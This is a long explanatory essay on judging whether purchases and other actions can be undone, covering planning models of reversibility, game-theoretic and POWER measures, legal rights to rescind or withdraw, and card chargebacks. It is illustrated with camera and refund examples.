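In their example, someone airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window may break it, and a broken window can't be repaired, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. They then add a safe way to close the window, which works only when the door is shut. If both were closed at the start, the agent can now undo the airing by shutting the door and then the window, so airing the room becomes strongly reversible.

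The door sometimes stays open when the agent tries to shut it. The guarantee still holds because of the *fairness assumption* that every possible outcome eventually occurs if the agent keeps taking an action in the same state. So the agent can keep pushing until the door shuts. Planners call a policy *strong-cyclic* if it may repeat a loop like this any number of times but, given fairness, always leaves it eventually. Med and colleagues count such policies as strong, while other planners reserve that word for policies that finish within a bounded number of steps.

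*Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) proved that deciding weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete and deciding strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete. Checking that an undo is guaranteed can therefore take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model's description.

### Reversal budgets

Even a guaranteed undo may cost too much, so Canonaco and colleagues attach a cost to every step and define two budgets. Each possible outcome of the action has a cheapest course of events that leads back from it, and the *weak reversal budget* is the highest cost among these. The *strong reversal budget* is the most the agent might have to spend on the way back under the policy that keeps this maximum lowest. If every policy that guarantees the undo contains a loop, there is no maximum and the strong budget is unbounded.

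In the shopping example, getting from a placed order back to an item in the cart costs 3 if the parcel hasn't shipped and 12 if it has (10 of that for the return), so the weak budget is 12. But either way the agent has to search for the item again, and the item may sell out after the search but before the agent adds it to the cart. The agent then has to search again, and nothing limits how often this can happen, so the strong budget is unbounded.

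A user who only wants the money back doesn't need the item in the cart again, and getting the money back costs at most 10 in this model. Even the full return to the cart may have a low expected cost. If each attempt to add the item succeeds independently with probability q, the expected cost after shipping is 10 + 2/q, which is about 12.2 if q is 0.9 and 14 if q is 0.5. Canonaco and colleagues don't calculate expected costs because their models have no probabilities.

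They also tried their method on 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. It found an undo with a bounded worst case for 383 actions and only a strong-cyclic undo for 506. But 504 of the 506 came from a single problem, Zeno, and the method left 813 actions unclassified, so the totals are a poor guide to how common strong-cyclic undos are elsewhere.

They propose that AI agents ask a human before taking any action that lacks an acceptable strong budget. This includes irreversible actions, actions that are only weakly reversible, and actions whose undo might loop forever.

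### A seller who may refuse

In the published example, the seller accepts every return. Suppose instead that a return request can end in either a refund or a final refusal. Then no policy is guaranteed to undo the order once the parcel has shipped, so placing the order is only weakly reversible.

The weak budget is still 12 because it counts only the cheapest sequence of events that undoes the order, in which the seller agrees to the return. The figure is the same whether the seller accepts 99% of returns or 1%. A user who reads "reversible for 12" on a screen could easily think that paying 12 guarantees a return, when it only covers asking for one, with an unstated chance of refusal. The approval rule, by contrast, is too cautious. It would send a human every order from a shop that may refuse returns, even if the shop hardly ever does.

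If the agent can ask again after a refusal, at a cost of 10 each time, a refusal leads back to the state before the request. Under the fairness assumption the seller must eventually agree, so the order becomes strongly reversible, although with an unbounded budget. This change comes only from letting the agent repeat its request, since the seller has not promised to agree.

### Asking again

The fairness assumption makes sense for the machines that planners usually have in mind. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) gives the example of a robot that tries to remove a block from a table. The robot can rely on trial and error if it expects only a finite amount of bad luck. This amounts to assuming that each outcome has a probability above zero, which may be unknown. The robot eventually succeeds however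 small that probability is. Applied to refunds, the assumption gives the same guarantee for a shop that grants one request in a hundred as for one that grants ninety-nine.

Aminof and colleagues distinguish this *stochastic fairness* from *state-action fairness*, which requires only that every outcome keep occurring if the agent keeps trying. A clerk who strictly alternates between yes and no satisfies state-action fairness. Under either assumption, an undo that needs a single yes eventually succeeds if the agent keeps asking. An undo that needs two in a row will eventually succeed with a clerk who decides at random, but never with one who alternates.

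If every request succeeds with the same probability p, independently of earlier requests, the chance of at least one success in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each request has the same independent chance of being granted, the chance that at least one succeeds approaches 100% as the agent makes more requests, but the undo window may close long before then. With a 5% chance per request and one request a week during a 30-day window, the agent can ask about four times, for a total chance of about 19%.

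With people, the bigger problem is usually the assumption that each answer is independent of the last, as with the manager who refuses every opened box. The agent may not know the policy beforehand, but after the first answer, asking again adds nothing.

The next table compares three populations of shops, all of which grant 30% of first requests. In the first, managers decide each request afresh. In the second, 40% of managers always refuse, and the rest grant half of all requests at random. In the third, 30% of managers always agree and the rest always refuse.

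| Requests made | Every request decided afresh | 40% always refuse, others grant half | Every manager has a fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% | 30% |

The middle column is calculated as (1 − f) × (1 − (1 − q)^n), where f is the share of managers who always refuse, q is the chance that one of the others grants a given request, and n is the number of requests. The agent's chance of success can't rise above 1 − f, however often it asks. Data on first requests can't show which column is right, because the top row is the same in all of them. An agent deciding whether to ask again needs records of how other people's repeat requests turned out.

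In the middle case, each refusal is also evidence that the manager always refuses. The chance that the next request succeeds falls from 30% to 21% after one refusal, 14% after two and 8% after three. If the refund is worth $50 and each trip to the shop costs $4, as with the jumper earlier, a third trip is worthwhile. A fourth falls just short, because its chance of success is 7.9% before rounding, which gives an expected refund of about $3.95. An agent that assumed the manager decided afresh each time would expect to gain $11 from every trip and would keep going back after every refusal.

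A second request has a better chance when something has changed, for example if the buyer has found the receipt or a different person is deciding. In the model, that is a request in a new state, so its chance of success needs a separate estimate. The fairness assumption is closest to true in a large call centre, where each call reaches a different clerk with some discretion, though the clerk may read the notes on the previous call.

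A planner can make different assumptions about different actions. In *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021) let the designer say which actions are fair and treat the rest as *adversarial*, meaning that the plan must work whatever their outcomes are. A shopping agent could then treat stock levels as fair and refund requests as adversarial. Its plan could assume that an item will eventually be in stock if it keeps checking, but would have to work even if the seller always refuses a refund. Calling the request adversarial doesn't imply that the seller is hostile.

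Rodriguez and colleagues also allow conditional fairness. An assumption written A/B means that the actions in A are fair as long as the agent takes those in B only finitely many times. This could describe a shop that considers each polite request afresh unless the customer keeps abusing the staff, but someone still has to know that the shop works that way.

### What the buyer can do alone

An adversarial refund request is still just an action of the agent's with an unpredictable outcome. *Alternating-time temporal logic* instead gives the seller moves of its own. In the models that Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), use, every player chooses a move at each step, and the moves together determine the next state. For any group of players A, the formula

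⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ◇ restored

is true if the group has a strategy that eventually brings about restoration whatever everyone else does. (The diamond stands for "eventually".) To find out who can undo a sale, one can compare

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ ◇ restored

⟨⟨agent, seller⟩⟩ ◇ restored

If the agent's own formula is true, the agent can undo the sale unilaterally. If only the joint formula for agent and seller is true, the sale can be undone, but not by the agent alone. Alur and colleagues make the same distinction for processors that share memory. They use "collaborative possibility" to mean that the processors can all cooperate so that one of them can read a memory cell. "Adversarial possibility" is the stronger claim that this processor can get access no matter what the others do.

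When players take turns, a computer can check such a formula by working backwards:

1. Mark every state in which restoration has happened.
2. Mark any state where a member of the group moves next and at least one of the available moves leads to a marked state.
3. Mark any state where an outsider moves next and all of the available moves lead to marked states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing new to mark. The group can force restoration from the marked states and from no others.

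For the $740 camera, the procedure first marks the state in which the buyer has the refund. The state just before that is the one in which the manager is considering the request. If the group contains only the agent, the manager is an outsider who can refuse, so this state stays unmarked and the procedure ends. If the group also includes the manager, the procedure marks this state and then the one in which the agent can ask for the refund.

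Even an agent with a right to an undo can't force one alone if the model lets the seller break its obligations. A shop with a 30-day returns policy, for example, can still refuse to pay. But if a court can order payment and collect it, the agent and the court together can force a refund over the seller's objection. This makes it useful to find the smallest groups that can bring about restoration. A party that belongs to all of them has a veto. If head office can overrule the manager, the agent needs only one of them to agree, so neither has a veto.

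The deciding party may also be a committee whose members have no individual veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) gives the example of the original voting rules of the Council of the European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. An act proposed by the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. If repealing an act had required the same majority, no country could have blocked the repeal alone, but any group with at least six votes could have, such as France and Belgium. Someone hoping for a repeal would have had to predict whether countries with that many votes between them would oppose it.

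Alur and colleagues point out that an ability of the ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ kind still holds when other components join the system, while a mere possibility may not. Developers who test an agent's undo in a sandbox, where nobody else acts, should therefore consider that it may have worked only because there was no one to object.

The backwards procedure assumes players can see the whole state, but customers rarely see the shop's rules or the notes it keeps on them. Alur and colleagues prove that when players have only partial information, the general problem is undecidable, meaning no procedure gives the right answer in every case.

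A strategy that ensures restoration can be very expensive. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) extends the logic to check whether a group has a single strategy that both achieves its goal and keeps its long-run average payoff above a threshold. The two must be checked together because a purchasing department might be able to recover every disputed payment by suing, and keep its legal costs down by never suing, but have no strategy that does both.

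For ordinary purchases, a more basic problem is that the test depends on everything the other party could do, regardless of how likely it is. A department store that grants 98% of refund requests therefore fails the test just as a fraudster does.

### Adding what the other party wants

One remedy is to include the other party's preferences in the model. Li and Lorini do this in *Reasoning about Welfare-Affecting Capabilities in Concurrent Games* (2026), for the kind of games that Alur and colleagues study. In their example, robot 0 is in a middle room and wants to reach a charging station. Each adjoining room has one, and robots 1 and 2 each guard one of the two doorways, which they can block or free. Robot 0 can't get through if both guards block, but either guard can let it through.

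The two guards can also guarantee that robot 0 reaches a charger, by both standing aside. Li and Lorini call a group with this kind of ability a "potential benefactor". Since the guards can also guarantee that robot 0 never gets there, they are a "danger" to it too. A shop that may grant or refuse a refund is likewise both a potential benefactor and a danger to its customer.

In the example, the guards want to keep robot 0 out. Anyone who knows this will expect them to block it, even though robot 0 and a guard could easily open the way together. Knowing who could cooperate narrows down whose preferences matter, and knowing those preferences helps predict what will happen. The logic covers only what groups can do for or to each other, so predicting what they will do is a further step.

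### Multi-agent POWER

Another approach is to take the other party's behaviour as given and measure how well the agent can do against it. midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, propose such a measure. (The usernames belong to Jacob Stavrianos and to Alexander Turner, who proposed AUP.) For a single agent, POWER is roughly the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Their version for several players is

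POWER_i(σ) = average over goals t of [ max over actions a of E(r_i(t, a) | σ_−i) ]

Here σ lists everyone's strategies, and σ_−i lists the strategies of everyone except player i. The term E(r_i(t, a) | σ_−i) is player i's expected reward from action a if its goal is t and the others follow those strategies. We find the highest expected reward for each goal, then average these rewards over the goals the player might have.

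Stavrianos illustrates this with a team project. Your POWER is highest if your teammates do whatever you want and lowest if they do everything they can to stop you. More often, their goals partly overlap with yours, and your POWER is somewhere in between.

The same calculation works for the buyer of the $740 camera. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the buyer will want to keep it and a 10% chance that they will want the money back, and that achieving either goal is worth 1. After the purchase, the buyer's POWER is 0.9 + 0.1p. It is 1 if the manager always gives refunds, 0.96 if the manager agrees 60% of the time, and 0.9 if the manager never agrees. At the shop that refunds 98% of returns, it is 0.998. These differences are small because the buyer will probably want to keep the camera.

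Unlike the coalition test, POWER distinguishes a generous shop from a strict one. It also makes explicit that p is part of the manager's strategy, so one can change the strategy and recalculate. The published definition covers games in which all players move once, at the same time, so to use it for refunds, one has to treat the manager's rule for answering requests as a strategy chosen in advance.

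POWER can also be calculated for the seller. Suppose that only the $740 matters, and that either the buyer or the shop must end up with it. The buyer's strategy is to ask for a refund, and the shop's is to refund anyone who asks. Given the shop's strategy, the buyer can get $740, but given the buyer's, the shop could keep the $740 by refusing. Their POWERs add up to $1,480, although only $740 is available. The buyer has this POWER only as long as the shop doesn't start refusing refunds.

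Stavrianos proves that in a game where the players' rewards always add up to the same constant, the sum of their POWERs is at least that constant. It equals the constant exactly when the strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the others'. In the refund example, the shop's best response is to refuse, which leaves the buyer with nothing and the shop with $740. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post, found it counterintuitive that total POWER is greater the worse everybody plays. Turner replied that better play leaves fewer mistakes for others to exploit, and that naive intuitions about power are wrong here.

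In most real refunds, by contrast, the shop gets the camera back and may keep a customer, so granting the refund can be its best response. The buyer's POWER then doesn't depend on the shop making a mistake. An observed refund rate will probably last if the shop gains by agreeing. If the shop loses money every time it agrees, the rate depends on habit, kindness, or nobody at the shop having calculated the loss.

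### Predicting the other party's strategy

Turner wrote in the comments that he first considered defining power as the ability to enforce one's will "even against the best efforts of the other players". This definition is close to the coalition test, but he decided that it "wasn't quite right" and eventually held the other players' strategies fixed instead.

The commenter adamShimi objected that this moves the difficulty elsewhere, because taking the other players' strategies as an input "creates a whole new complex problem of inferring strategies". Turner's original idea didn't require anyone to find out what the other players would actually do. adamShimi acknowledged that using Nash equilibria deals with part of the problem, since an equilibrium gives a candidate for what everyone will do.

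The objection is correct. For refunds, most of the work is finding out how often the manager agrees. Checking a figure such as p = 0.6 could take weeks, even though entering it in the formula takes a second. But this isn't a reason to prefer the coalition test, which avoids predicting the manager's choice only by giving the same answer for every manager who is free to refuse. Any estimate that distinguishes a generous shop from a strict one has to include a prediction of what each will do.

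Nash equilibria are of limited help because the agent needs to know the shop's payoffs to find one, and a game may have several. Turner also sets aside the advantage a player can get by committing first, as when a driver in a game of chicken tears off the steering wheel so that the other driver has to swerve. An "all sales final" sign works a little like this. A manager who might have given in to a good argument can point to the sign, and customers who have read it may not ask.

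Later work on measuring power also depends on a model. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that AI systems should softly maximize a measure of people's long-term power. Its algorithms compute this measure from a given world model, so errors in that model about how people behave would carry over into the result.

### Choosing a model

Which model suits a case depends mainly on what the agent knows about the other party. Fairness is best kept for steps that nobody decides, such as whether an item is in stock or a web page loads. For steps that someone does decide, the choice looks roughly like this:

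| What the agent knows about the other party | Suitable model | Result for the $740 camera | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it is able to do | Coalition test, or planning with the refund request treated as adversarial | The buyer can't force a refund, but the buyer and the manager can bring one about together | Gives the same answer for a generous shop and a fraudulent one |
| How often it agrees | Transition probabilities, with some sellers who always refuse | A 60% chance on the first request, and less on each repeat | Goes wrong if the reasons for refusing don't apply to this request, or if the seller changes its policy |
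| What it gains and loses by agreeing | A game with preferences, or POWER calculated for the strategy that those preferences suggest | A refund is likely if keeping the customer is worth more to the shop than the loss on an opened box | Depends on guessing the shop's incentives correctly, and on the manager acting on them |

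## Find out whether the other party may refuse

Predicting whether a shop manager will agree to a refund is only worthwhile if the manager is allowed to refuse. The agent should therefore read the contract and the law that governs it before modelling anyone's preferences.

### Powers, claims and requests

The word "right" makes this reading harder, because people use it for several different things. A customer with a "right to return" a camera might be able to cancel the sale by email, or might only have permission to ask. The American legal scholar Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld set out to clear up this confusion. Hohfeld (1919), in *Fundamental Legal Conceptions*, sorted legal relations into four pairs, in which one person's position always implies the other's. Applied to a buyer who wants to undo a sale, they look like this:

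| Buyer's position | Shop's position | What it means for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | The shop owes the buyer the money |
| Power | Liability | The buyer can cancel the sale by their own act, whether or not the shop agrees |
| No-right | Privilege | The shop does nothing wrong by keeping the money |
| Disability | Immunity | Nothing the buyer does alone can cancel the sale |

"Liability" here means only that someone else can change your legal position. A buyer who can only ask to undo the sale has a no-right and a disability. A shop that posts an "all sales final" sign claims that it may keep customers' money (their no-right) and that they can't cancel (their disability).

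In one of Hohfeld's examples, a traveller who asks an innkeeper for a room and offers to pay puts the innkeeper under a duty to take them in. Until then, the innkeeper has only a liability. A shop with a returns policy is in much the same position. A customer who brings a camera back within 30 days exercises a power, and from then on has a claim to a refund.

Many undos by right combine a power to cancel with a claim to get something back, and each can fail separately. The power fails if the buyer acts too late, in the wrong form or without a ground that the rules require. The claim fails if the shop doesn't pay. The power is enough to undo the action only when nothing has to be returned, as when someone cancels a free trial before the first payment. An agent that sees a "cancel" button on a paid order shouldn't record the order as something it can undo alone.

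Having a power is also different from having permission to use it. A landowner who has promised a neighbour not to sell to a developer can still sell to them, and the developer will then own the land. Similarly, suppose a jeweller buys a ring that belonged to a customer's grandmother and promises to keep it for a week in case the customer changes their mind. If the jeweller breaks the promise and sells the ring, the new owner can probably keep it, and the customer has a claim to compensation instead.

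The wording of a policy usually shows which relation it creates. "You may cancel within 30 days" describes a power, "we will refund you" a duty, and "we may refund you at our discretion" a privilege. "Subject to approval" is harder to classify. If the shop only checks whether the camera is undamaged, it isn't free to refuse an undamaged one, although it might judge the damage wrongly or dishonestly. If approval depends on whatever the manager thinks, the customer is asking for a favour. An agent that can't tell which is meant can ask the shop what would lead it to refuse. A list of conditions suggests that the shop has a duty to give the refund when they are met, while an answer like "it depends" suggests that it is free to refuse.

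The same reading works for private rules, such as card networks' grounds for a chargeback or the rules on when a bank needs another bank's consent to recall a transfer.

### Rescission: grounds and notice

*Rescission* sets a contract aside so that both sides return what they received, but regret isn't enough to justify it. Section 1689 of the California Civil Code lets one party rescind if their consent resulted from mistake, fraud, duress or menace (both kinds of coercion), or undue influence (the misuse of trust or authority over someone). A party can also rescind if the other side, through its own fault, fails to deliver what it promised in return. English law allows rescission for misrepresentation, a false statement that led someone into the contract, whether it was a lie, a careless error or an innocent one. Nearly all these grounds concern what happened before the contract was made.

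Section 1689 separately allows rescission when all the parties consent. This needs no ground, but any party can refuse, so it is an undo by request until everyone has agreed. After that, the parties have claims against each other under the new agreement. People use "rescission" for both this and rescission on a ground, which can mislead an agent that reads or drafts the letters. "We hereby rescind" exercises a power if the writer has a ground, and is otherwise only an offer to undo the contract.

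A party who wants to rescind a contract must then give notice or go to court. In *Jesinoski v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court described two traditional forms of rescission in American law. Rescission at law required the party to return what they had received before rescinding, while rescission in equity required a court decree. Under California's current Civil Code section 1691, a party who knows they have grounds to rescind must promptly give notice and return everything of value they received, or offer to return it if the other side does the same. If the other side doesn't pay, section 1692 lets the party sue for the money, so the contract may have ended months before anyone gets anything back.

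### A house full of moths

A recent English case shows how complicated the mutual return can be. In 2019, Iya Patarkatsishvili and Yevhen Hunyak bought a London house for £32.5 million, and its insulation turned out to be seriously infested with clothes moths. Before the sale, the seller, William Woodward-Fisher, had said in written replies to questions that he knew of no vermin infestation, although he had read at least two pest-control reports about the moths. According to the High Court's *Patarkatsishvili and another v Woodward Fisher press summary* (2025), the judge found that three of his replies were false, that he had not honestly believed them, and that the buyers could rescind.

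The court found that the buyers had relied on the seller's replies, even though they hadn't read them, because their lawyers had and the buyers knew that the paperwork as a whole raised no problem. A court might not treat a software agent like a firm of solicitors, but anyone who buys through an agent has a good reason to keep the seller's replies.

The couple had lived in the house for more than five years, so they had to give credit for its use. In the full judgment, which the National Archives publish as *Iya Patarkatsishvili & Anor v William Woodward-Fisher*, the judge valued that use at £21,000 a week, or about £6.3 million by February 2025, to be subtracted from the price. The seller in turn owed interest and damages, including about £3.7 million for the tax the couple had paid on the purchase.

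Woodward-Fisher couldn't repay the price until he had resold the house, but the judge held that this was no defence. The buyers would hand the house back first and keep a *lien* on it, which would secure their claim to the money. The judge found no earlier case in which a court had ordered a return on these terms. So before the trial, the buyers could have had strong evidence of fraud without knowing whether a court would reverse the sale this way.

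### What can block rescission

Even a party with a good ground can lose the right to rescind in several ways.

The law firm Walker Morris (2015) gives *affirmation* as one way an innocent party can lose the right to undo a contract. Affirmation means carrying on with the contract after learning of a ground for undoing it. An agent that discovers a false description should therefore tell its user before it orders accessories, makes the next payment or otherwise acts as if the purchase stands.

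The other party may also be able to refuse because of delay, though courts sometimes allow a long one. Under *Civil Code section 1693*, late notice defeats a claim in California only if it has substantially harmed the other party's position. In England, a buyer has a reasonable time to rescind, which depends heavily on the facts. In *Salt v Stratstone*, a man in 2007 bought a Cadillac that the dealer had described as "brand new". The Court of Appeal let him rescind even though he first tried to do so more than three years after the purchase, according to CMS's *Court of Appeal clarifies when damages are recoverable in lieu of rescission*.

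A sale can become impossible to undo once a third party acquires the property. If a fraudster tricks someone into selling a ring and then resells it to an innocent buyer, that buyer normally keeps it. The original seller has no fixed period in which to undo the sale, because the fraudster could resell the ring at any time. Prompt notice therefore helps, even where the law would excuse a delay.

Finally, it may be impossible to give back what each side received, but this bar applies in fewer cases than it might seem. Woodward-Fisher argued that the couple's new floors and furniture, and several years of wear, had made it a fundamentally different house. The judge rejected this, partly because the valuation experts agreed that the house was still worth £32.5 million, and noted that a payment could make up for any loss of value. The Court of Appeal took a similar view of the Cadillac. The note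 *Rescission for Misrepresentation* (2016) explains that a fall in the value of the buyer's purchase doesn't by itself prevent rescission.

An English court can also keep a contract in force and award damages instead of undoing it. Section 2(2) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, quoted in Clyde & Co's *Misrepresentation* (2015), allows this when the false statement was careless or innocent. In the Cadillac case, the Court of Appeal held that a court can do this only while the buyer could still rescind. A buyer who faces none of the bars may therefore get money and still have the car. That would suit someone who cares only about the loss, but not someone who needs to get rid of the car.

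### Rights to withdraw without a reason

Statutes let some buyers cancel a purchase without giving a reason. This makes it much easier to predict whether the purchase can be undone, because the agent can check what kind of purchase it is and whether the cancellation period has ended, without proving what anyone knew or said.

The UK's 14-day rule for online purchases, which applied to the jumper earlier, comes from the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011). Its Article 9, *Right of withdrawal*, also covers contracts made away from the trader's premises. Exceptions include goods made to the customer's specifications and hotel bookings for fixed dates. The buyer normally pays to return the goods, and the seller can withhold the refund until they arrive or the buyer proves they have been sent.

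The consumer also has to prove that they withdrew, according to LawPlayer's copy of *Article 11 of Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011). Since 19 June 2026, a newer rule has made this easier by requiring traders who sell to consumers through a website or app to provide an online withdrawal function (De Smedt, *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*). The function must carry the words "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and the trader must keep it available throughout the withdrawal period, according to Better Regulation's *Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023). The trader then has to send an acknowledgement with the date and time, which an agent should save.

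Buyers may have the right to withdraw even if a shop has no withdrawal button. The shop may be breaking the rule that requires one, or its country may have been slow to adopt that rule. Shortly before the deadline, Pinsent Masons' *'Withdrawal button' rule set to impact e-commerce in the EU* reported that most EU countries, but not all, had put the change into national law. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* points out that consumers can still withdraw by form or email. The button only delivers the notice of withdrawal, so the buyer still depends on the trader for the refund.

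The US federal regulation *Customer Service Plan*, in the eCFR, requires airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare without payment or to let the customer cancel without penalty, for at least 24 hours. This applies only if the customer books at least a week before departure, so a traveller who books on Monday for the coming Saturday isn't covered.

The airline can choose whether to offer an unpaid hold or a refund on cancellation. A traveller with an unpaid hold can undo it unilaterally by letting it lapse, with no money to recover. A traveller who has paid has a right to cancel but must wait for the refund. The regulation puts the duty on the airline, so an agent that books through a travel website should check what the website itself promises.

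### Cancelling a mortgage by letter

The US Truth in Lending Act lets some borrowers rescind a loan secured by their home. The current regulation, *Right of rescission*, in the eCFR, covers many refinancings but not loans to buy the home. The borrower has until midnight of the third business day to rescind and needs no reason. If the lender fails to deliver the required notice or certain disclosures about the loan's cost, the right can last up to three years, but it ends earlier if the borrower sells the home.

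The regulation also sets the order of the returns:

1. The borrower sends written notice. The lender's security interest in the home becomes void, and the borrower owes no interest or fees.
2. Within 20 calendar days, the lender returns any money it has received and does the paperwork to release the home.
3. The borrower then returns what the lender advanced.

A court can change the second and third steps. Rescinding is easy in the first three business days because the lender may not pay out the loan, except into escrow, until that period ends. A borrower who rescinds two years later may have spent the money and will have to raise it again to repay the lender.

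Larry and Cheryle Jesinoski refinanced their home with a $611,000 loan in February 2007. Exactly three years later, they sent a letter rescinding it. Bank of America, which had taken over the original lender, refused to accept the rescission, and the couple sued a year and a day after sending the letter. The lower courts held that the couple had sued too late, because a borrower had to file a lawsuit within the three years. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in 2015. The statute gives the right to rescind "by notifying the creditor", so a letter within three years was enough.

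This settled how borrowers exercise the power, but not whether the Jesinoskis had it. After three days, they could rescind only if the lender had failed to deliver everything it was required to. They argued that it had given them two copies of the notice in total, when the rules required two each. But each had signed a form acknowledging two copies. To rebut this, they relied on their memory of what a mortgage adviser had told them about their file, and the adviser remembered nothing about it. In *Jesinoski v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc* (2018), eight years after they had sent the letter, the Eighth Circuit ruled against them for lack of proof, even though their letter was in the right form and sent just in time.

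Teresa Lavis had a better case but still couldn't undo her loan quickly. Her lender failed to make the required disclosures when it gave her a reverse mortgage, a loan against a home that usually falls due when the borrower dies. In May 2016 she sent a letter rescinding the loan, which the lender ignored, and she sued that November. In *Lavis v. Reverse Mortgage Solutions, Inc* (2022, published on FindLaw), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that her letter had exercised the right to rescind but had not completed the rescission, which required the lender's cooperation or a court's intervention. The trial court had let Lavis keep the loan of about $60,000 because the lender had ignored its duties. The appeals court overturned this and sent the case back to settle what each side had to return. Meanwhile, the lender's bankruptcy had wiped out her separate claim for damages.

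The appeals court had to account for a sentence in *Jesinoski* that "rescission is effected when the borrower notifies the creditor". It read the sentence as concerning only the kind of notice a borrower must give. This narrower reading seems right insofar as it prevents borrowers from removing the lender's security just by alleging a violation, whether or not one occurred. Lavis's side could fairly object that a power to cancel by letter is much less useful if the lender can stall by not answering, though the letter still lets a borrower meet the three-year deadline without the expense of a lawsuit. The dispute matters less than it might seem for estimating how reversible a loan is, because on either reading a borrower whose lender ignores the letter will probably need a court before the money moves.

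### A checklist, and the two cameras again

An agent can place an undo route in the right grade, and find its weak points, by answering six questions:

1. Who must act? The person who gives notice and the person who has to return something may be different.
2. On what ground? Some routes need none, some need a fact such as a missing disclosure, and some depend on the deciding party's goodwill.
3. By when? There is a deadline for using the route and often another for the other party to perform.
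4. With what proof? The agent should know what it would show to someone who denied everything.
5. At whose cost? This includes postage, fees and any payment for having used the item.
6. What happens if the other party defaults? A duty that nobody can afford to enforce may be worth little more than a favour.

For the two camera sellers, still assuming that no consumer law overrides their terms, the answers are roughly these:

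| Question | $800 seller, returns within 30 days | $740 seller, all sales final unless a manager agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The buyer returns the camera, then the shop pays | The manager agrees, then the buyer returns the camera and the shop pays |
| On what ground? | None, if the camera meets the policy's conditions | Whatever persuades the manager |
| By when? | 30 days for the buyer, and whatever the policy sets for the refund | No fixed date, but sooner is probably better |
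| With what proof? | A receipt and a copy of the policy from the day of purchase | A receipt and, if the manager agrees, the agreement in writing |
| At whose cost? | The buyer's, for the trip or postage, unless the policy differs | The same, plus any fee the manager asks for |
| What if they default? | The buyer can complain or sue for the refund | A refusal isn't a default. If the manager agrees and the shop doesn't pay, the buyer can complain or sue |

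Suppose the $800 seller may refuse to take back an opened box. This user's main worry is that the camera won't fit their lenses, and the natural way to find out is to open the box and try. Once they do, they lose the right to return it and have to ask for a favour, as they would at the cheaper shop. Unless the agent can check the fit another way, the extra $60 buys almost no protection against that problem.

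The cheaper sale may be easier to undo than the sign suggests, even where no consumer law overrides the sign. Before buying, the agent can ask the $740 seller in writing whether the camera fits the user's lenses. An honest "no" would prevent an unsuitable purchase, while a false "yes" may give the buyer a ground for rescission, with the message as proof. Few people would go to court over $740, but a manager who has seen the message has a better reason to agree to undo the sale.

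## Estimate the chance of getting a card payment back

A buyer who paid by card can often try to get the money back without going to court. They can ask the seller for a refund, which only the seller can approve. If that fails, they can ask the *issuer*, the bank that gave them the card, for a chargeback. The issuer and the card network can overrule the seller, but they can also turn the buyer down.

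### Asking the seller

The estimate starts with the seller's stated policy. If the purchase meets the policy's conditions, or the buyer has a statutory right to withdraw, the refund is an undo by right. Otherwise it is an undo by request, and the agent needs evidence of how sellers use their discretion.

*Chargebacks* (2026), a white paper that Mastercard sponsored and the research firm Javelin produced, reports outcomes for customers who took a disputed card payment to the seller first. Of these customers, 31% got a refund or replacement, 44% got an answer to their question, and 25% went on to a chargeback.

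Some of these customers only wanted to know what a charge was for, so the 31% isn't quite the chance that a seller grants a refund. If everyone in the 44% was content with an explanation, sellers satisfied 31 of the other 56 customers in every 100, or 55%. If they all wanted their money back, sellers satisfied 31%. The true rate is probably between the two, and the rate for refunds alone is lower because the 31% includes replacements. These customers had a complaint about the payment, so for someone who has merely changed their mind, the seller's policy is a better guide than either figure.

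Sellers have a financial reason to settle early. Javelin surveyed executives at 200 US subscription and online merchants, each with annual revenue of at least $100 million. The executives reported that a chargeback costs them an average of $46 in outside fees and $82 in internal costs. A seller who expects a valid chargeback over a $60 jumper saves money by refunding it.

Visa also puts pressure on large sellers by monitoring their disputes. It adds a seller's fraud reports to its disputes on online and other remote purchases, then divides the total by the seller's settled transactions, according to Redo's *Chargeback statistics for 2026, with a named source for every number* (2026). In the US, Canada, the EU and Asia Pacific, Visa classes a seller as "excessive" if this ratio reaches 1.5% and the seller has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month. A dispute counts even if the seller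 wins it, but not if the seller settles it beforehand through an approved process. This gives a big retailer near the threshold a good reason to refund quickly, but puts no pressure on a shop with three disputes a month.

Merchants' suspicion of returns puts buyers at a disadvantage. The *2026 Chargeback Field Report* (Clements, 2026), which summarizes a survey by the dispute-services firm Chargebacks911, reports that merchants estimated 27.1% of returns were abusive. That figure is only a guess, but it helps explain why a manager might ask an honest customer for photographs and a receipt.

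A buyer can fairly mention a chargeback when asking for a refund if they have valid grounds for one. Without valid grounds, mentioning a chargeback is a threat, and a refund obtained that way shouldn't count towards the estimate, for the same reason that refunds obtained by threatening fake reviews didn't count.

### The steps of a chargeback

If the seller refuses or doesn't answer, the claim goes through up to five steps:

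1. The cardholder tells the issuer what went wrong. The issuer can reject the claim.
2. The issuer files a chargeback on one of the network's listed grounds, and the seller's bank takes the money from the seller. A missed deadline or an unsuitable ground can stop the claim here.
3. The seller accepts the loss or replies with evidence, which the industry calls *representment*.
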